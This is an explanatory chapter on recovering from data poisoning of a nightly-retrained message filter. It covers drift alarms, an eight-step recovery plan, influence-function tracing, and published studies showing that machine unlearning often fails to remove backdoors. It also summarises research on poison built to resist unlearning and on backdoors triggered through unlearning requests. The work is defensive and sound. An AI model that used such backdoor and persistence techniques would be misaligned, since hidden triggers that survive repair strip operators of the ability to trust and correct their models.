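Most drift alarms are not caused by attacks. Suppose an attack happens on one night in 1,000, and an alarm goes off on 80% of nights with an attack and 5% of nights without one. The company would get 18 or 19 alarms a year, and about one in 63 would be due to an attack.

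The company could investigate only when a second signal, such as a rise in complaints, appears on the same night. If that signal had the same error rates and were independent of the first, false alarms would fall to about one a year, but the company would miss 36% of attacks instead of 20%. In practice there would be more than one false alarm a year, because a holiday or a new kind of scam can set off both signals.

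Some pipelines retrain the model when an alarm is raised. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on an EU website, describes tools that let monitoring events trigger incremental retraining, which updates the existing model instead of starting again. It stresses that operators must be able to trace what changed, return to an earlier version or take the system offline.

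During an attack, such a pipeline trains on the planted messages that set off the alarm. If it also adds them to its comparison data, the alarm stops and the problem appears to be resolved. When a drift alarm goes off, it is safer to hold the new messages out of training while reviewers read a sample of the ones that changed the statistics most. If the cause is a new scam rather than an attack, this delays training the filter on it by a day.

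### Recovery in order

Once the company suspects poisoning, it should take these steps:

1. Stop automatic retraining and releases. Otherwise the next run will replace whatever version the company restores.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the messages, labels, models, settings and logs to storage that no pipeline account can change. Pause the deletion of messages after 30 days too, or the oldest evidence will disappear during the investigation.
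3. Return to a trusted version, trained before the poison arrived. If the filter is deleting customers' mail, do this at the same time as step 2.
4. Trace the planted messages, the accounts that sent them and every version trained on them. Provenance records make this much faster. Include any model that learned from a poisoned version's labels or generated text.
5. Remove the poisoned data from the training data, the test data and any processed copies. Close the attacker's way in by blocking accounts or revoking keys.
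6. Retrain from a trusted starting point.
7. Test the new version on the inputs that exposed the attack, as well as on the usual test set.
8. Restart the schedule, with a person approving the first few versions.

### Why restoring the model is not enough

A company on a five-hour release cycle like Cursor's that takes 48 hours to detect a poisoned version will have released nine more by then. If each version continues from the one before, all nine may also be poisoned. Going back one version would then restore another poisoned model, so the company would have to go back ten to reach the last version from before the poisoning.

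In the same 48 hours, the message company would release only two more versions. If it trains each version from scratch on the latest 30 days of messages, messages planted on night 1 will be in the training data for versions 1 to 30. By the time the company detects the attack, it will have trained three versions on the planted messages. If it then restores an old filter but leaves those messages in storage, the pipeline will train another 27 versions on them. An attack that lasts ten nights would affect 39 versions.

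If each version of the model is trained from the last, deleting the poisoned data leaves its influence in the parameters. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors fade with further training on clean data, but they couldn't predict how fast. The company therefore has to restore a trusted model as well as clean the data.

Removing only some of the poisoned data can also fail. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, put a small white patch and a false label on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Even after they removed 80% of the poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch, the remaining 100 images (0.2% of the data) were enough to keep the backdoor working.

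The message company should therefore delete more than the messages it can identify as poisoned. If it knows that all the poison arrived over three nights, it can delete all 300,000 messages from those nights. It loses 10% of its training data but doesn't have to identify the planted messages. If the attack has gone on for months, it would have to delete by account or source instead, and might miss some of the attacker's accounts.

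### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

When nobody knows where the poison came from, investigators can start from an input that the model got wrong. An influence function, a form of data attribution, gives each training example a score for that prediction:

influence = g · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient for the wrong prediction. It lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error if the wrong answer counted as correct. The gradient for training example i is gᵢ, and H describes how these gradients change as the parameters change. A high score means the example pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

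Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Delta-Influence* that influence scores alone often fail to identify poison. Their method also changes a misclassified image, for instance by blurring or rotating it, and pairs it with a random label. This breaks the image's connection with the poisoned examples, so their influence on it drops sharply. The method flags training examples whose influence drops under nearly every change, and the team then retrains the model without them.

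The researchers tested three attacks on each of two image collections, with 0.25% to 1% of the training images poisoned. They counted a repair as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Their method succeeded in all six tests, and the next best methods succeeded in three. But only 2% to 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In one test, it flagged roughly 3,800 images to catch all 500 poisoned ones.

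It didn't always need to find all the poisoned data to stop an attack. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When the team instead removed the other 81%, the attack still worked every time, so a small share of the poisoned images evidently caused most of the damage.

Complaints are a good starting point for this kind of tracing. When Li and colleagues instead started from a known poisoned training image in the same CIFAR-10 test, the repair failed. Starting from several misclassified images can also help. In a test with larger photographs and a visible patch, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and using ten made almost no further difference.

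If the message company had 100 planted messages and 13% of the flagged messages were poisoned, it would have to check about 750 flagged messages to find them all, which would take its reviewers two days. It would probably have to check more, because 100 messages in 3 million is a far smaller share than in these tests.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a tracing method for language models that can point to individual words in a training example, such as a trigger phrase. The method needs only one gradient calculation per example. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a separate model to learn the backdoor thoroughly while unlearning ordinary examples. Poisoned examples can then be identified because the model still fits them well, although it also fit some clean images well in the paper's CIFAR-10 test.

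Tracing results are estimates, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A supplier could do this to shift the blame for poisoned data. Retraining without the suspected examples is a stronger test but can take a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, this kind of check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or 24 days on ten GPUs.

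### Unlearning compared with full retraining

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The motive is cost, since a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. The team gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were GPT-2, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. No method removed every kind of poison, and none matched full retraining.

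The simplest repair method is further training on the clean data. After one attack lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 81.7%, further training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But further training typically failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's overall accuracy was good. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a repair, and a company that checked nothing else could put a model back into service with the attack still working.

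Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more computing than the methods were given. Li and colleagues got better results when they removed the images their method had flagged, with further training working about as well as retraining from scratch. The amount of extra training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender has identified all the poison.

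Some methods are designed for defenders who have found only part of the poison. Goel and colleagues tested one that weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. It removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely when the false labels swapped two classes, probably because that damage was spread over many parameters. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

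Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) found in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that Potion badly damaged models when the corruption was random mislabelling. Their method first adds spare neurons (small computing units) to the network, then uses the known bad examples to remove as much of the corruption as it can from the original part. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, sending the known bad examples through the same spare neurons. Undiscovered poison is meant to collect there too, so that deleting the spare neurons removes it.

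REM has been tested on small image models. In the main experiment, 1,000 training images were corrupted in one of three ways, and the method was given between 10% and 100% of them. On average, the repaired model gave the correct label for 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% for a model retrained without the known bad images. Accuracy on clean images was the same for both. These averages include many cases in which most of the poison stayed in the data used for retraining, so they don't show that REM beats retraining when a company has found all the poison.

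Attackers can also target the repair process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that makes unlearning slower and more compute-intensive. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), an attacker hides a backdoor during training and activates it later by asking the company to unlearn some clean data.

Full retraining is the most certain repair, as long as the company has removed all the poison from the training data. It is also cheap for the message company, which already trains a new filter every night. For a model that cost $100 million to train, even a 10% unlearning budget would be $10 million, with no guarantee of success. If the poison entered only during fine-tuning, the developer may have a cheaper option, which is to go back to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning on clean data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to choose between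 unlearning, which might not work, and full retraining, which would be very expensive.

### A recovery drill

The company can practise with harmless marked data in a copy of its pipeline, so that customers keep their normal filter.

1. One employee, who stays out of the investigation, writes 100 messages made of invented words, sends them from test accounts and reports them as spam. The employee keeps a list of the messages.
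2. The pipeline runs as usual while the employee sends a few more messages with the same words each day. The team records how long it takes to notice them and which signal revealed them. If nobody has noticed after a week, the employee forwards one of the blocked messages as a complaint.
3. The team carries out all eight recovery steps and times each one.
4. The employee compares the team's findings with the list. The team should have identified every version trained on the marked messages and left none of them in the data used for retraining.

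A second kind of mark can show whether the model itself is clean. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. The noise barely affects the model's performance but leaves a trace that a simple calculation can detect:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

Here ξ is the noise added to an example and ε is its standard deviation. The gradient g measures how the model's error would change with small changes to the original example. If the model has never trained on the marked examples, the scores average about zero. With 100 marked examples, an average above 0.2 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would suggest that the examples still influence the model.

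The calculation works only for models with these gradients, such as neural networks. The team also has to confirm that the average is clearly above zero before the repair, because otherwise an average near zero afterwards would not show that the repair worked. A hundred marked messages among 3 million may be too few to leave a measurable trace. In their main tests, Pawelczyk and colleagues marked 1.5% of the training data, which would be 45,000 messages for the message filter.
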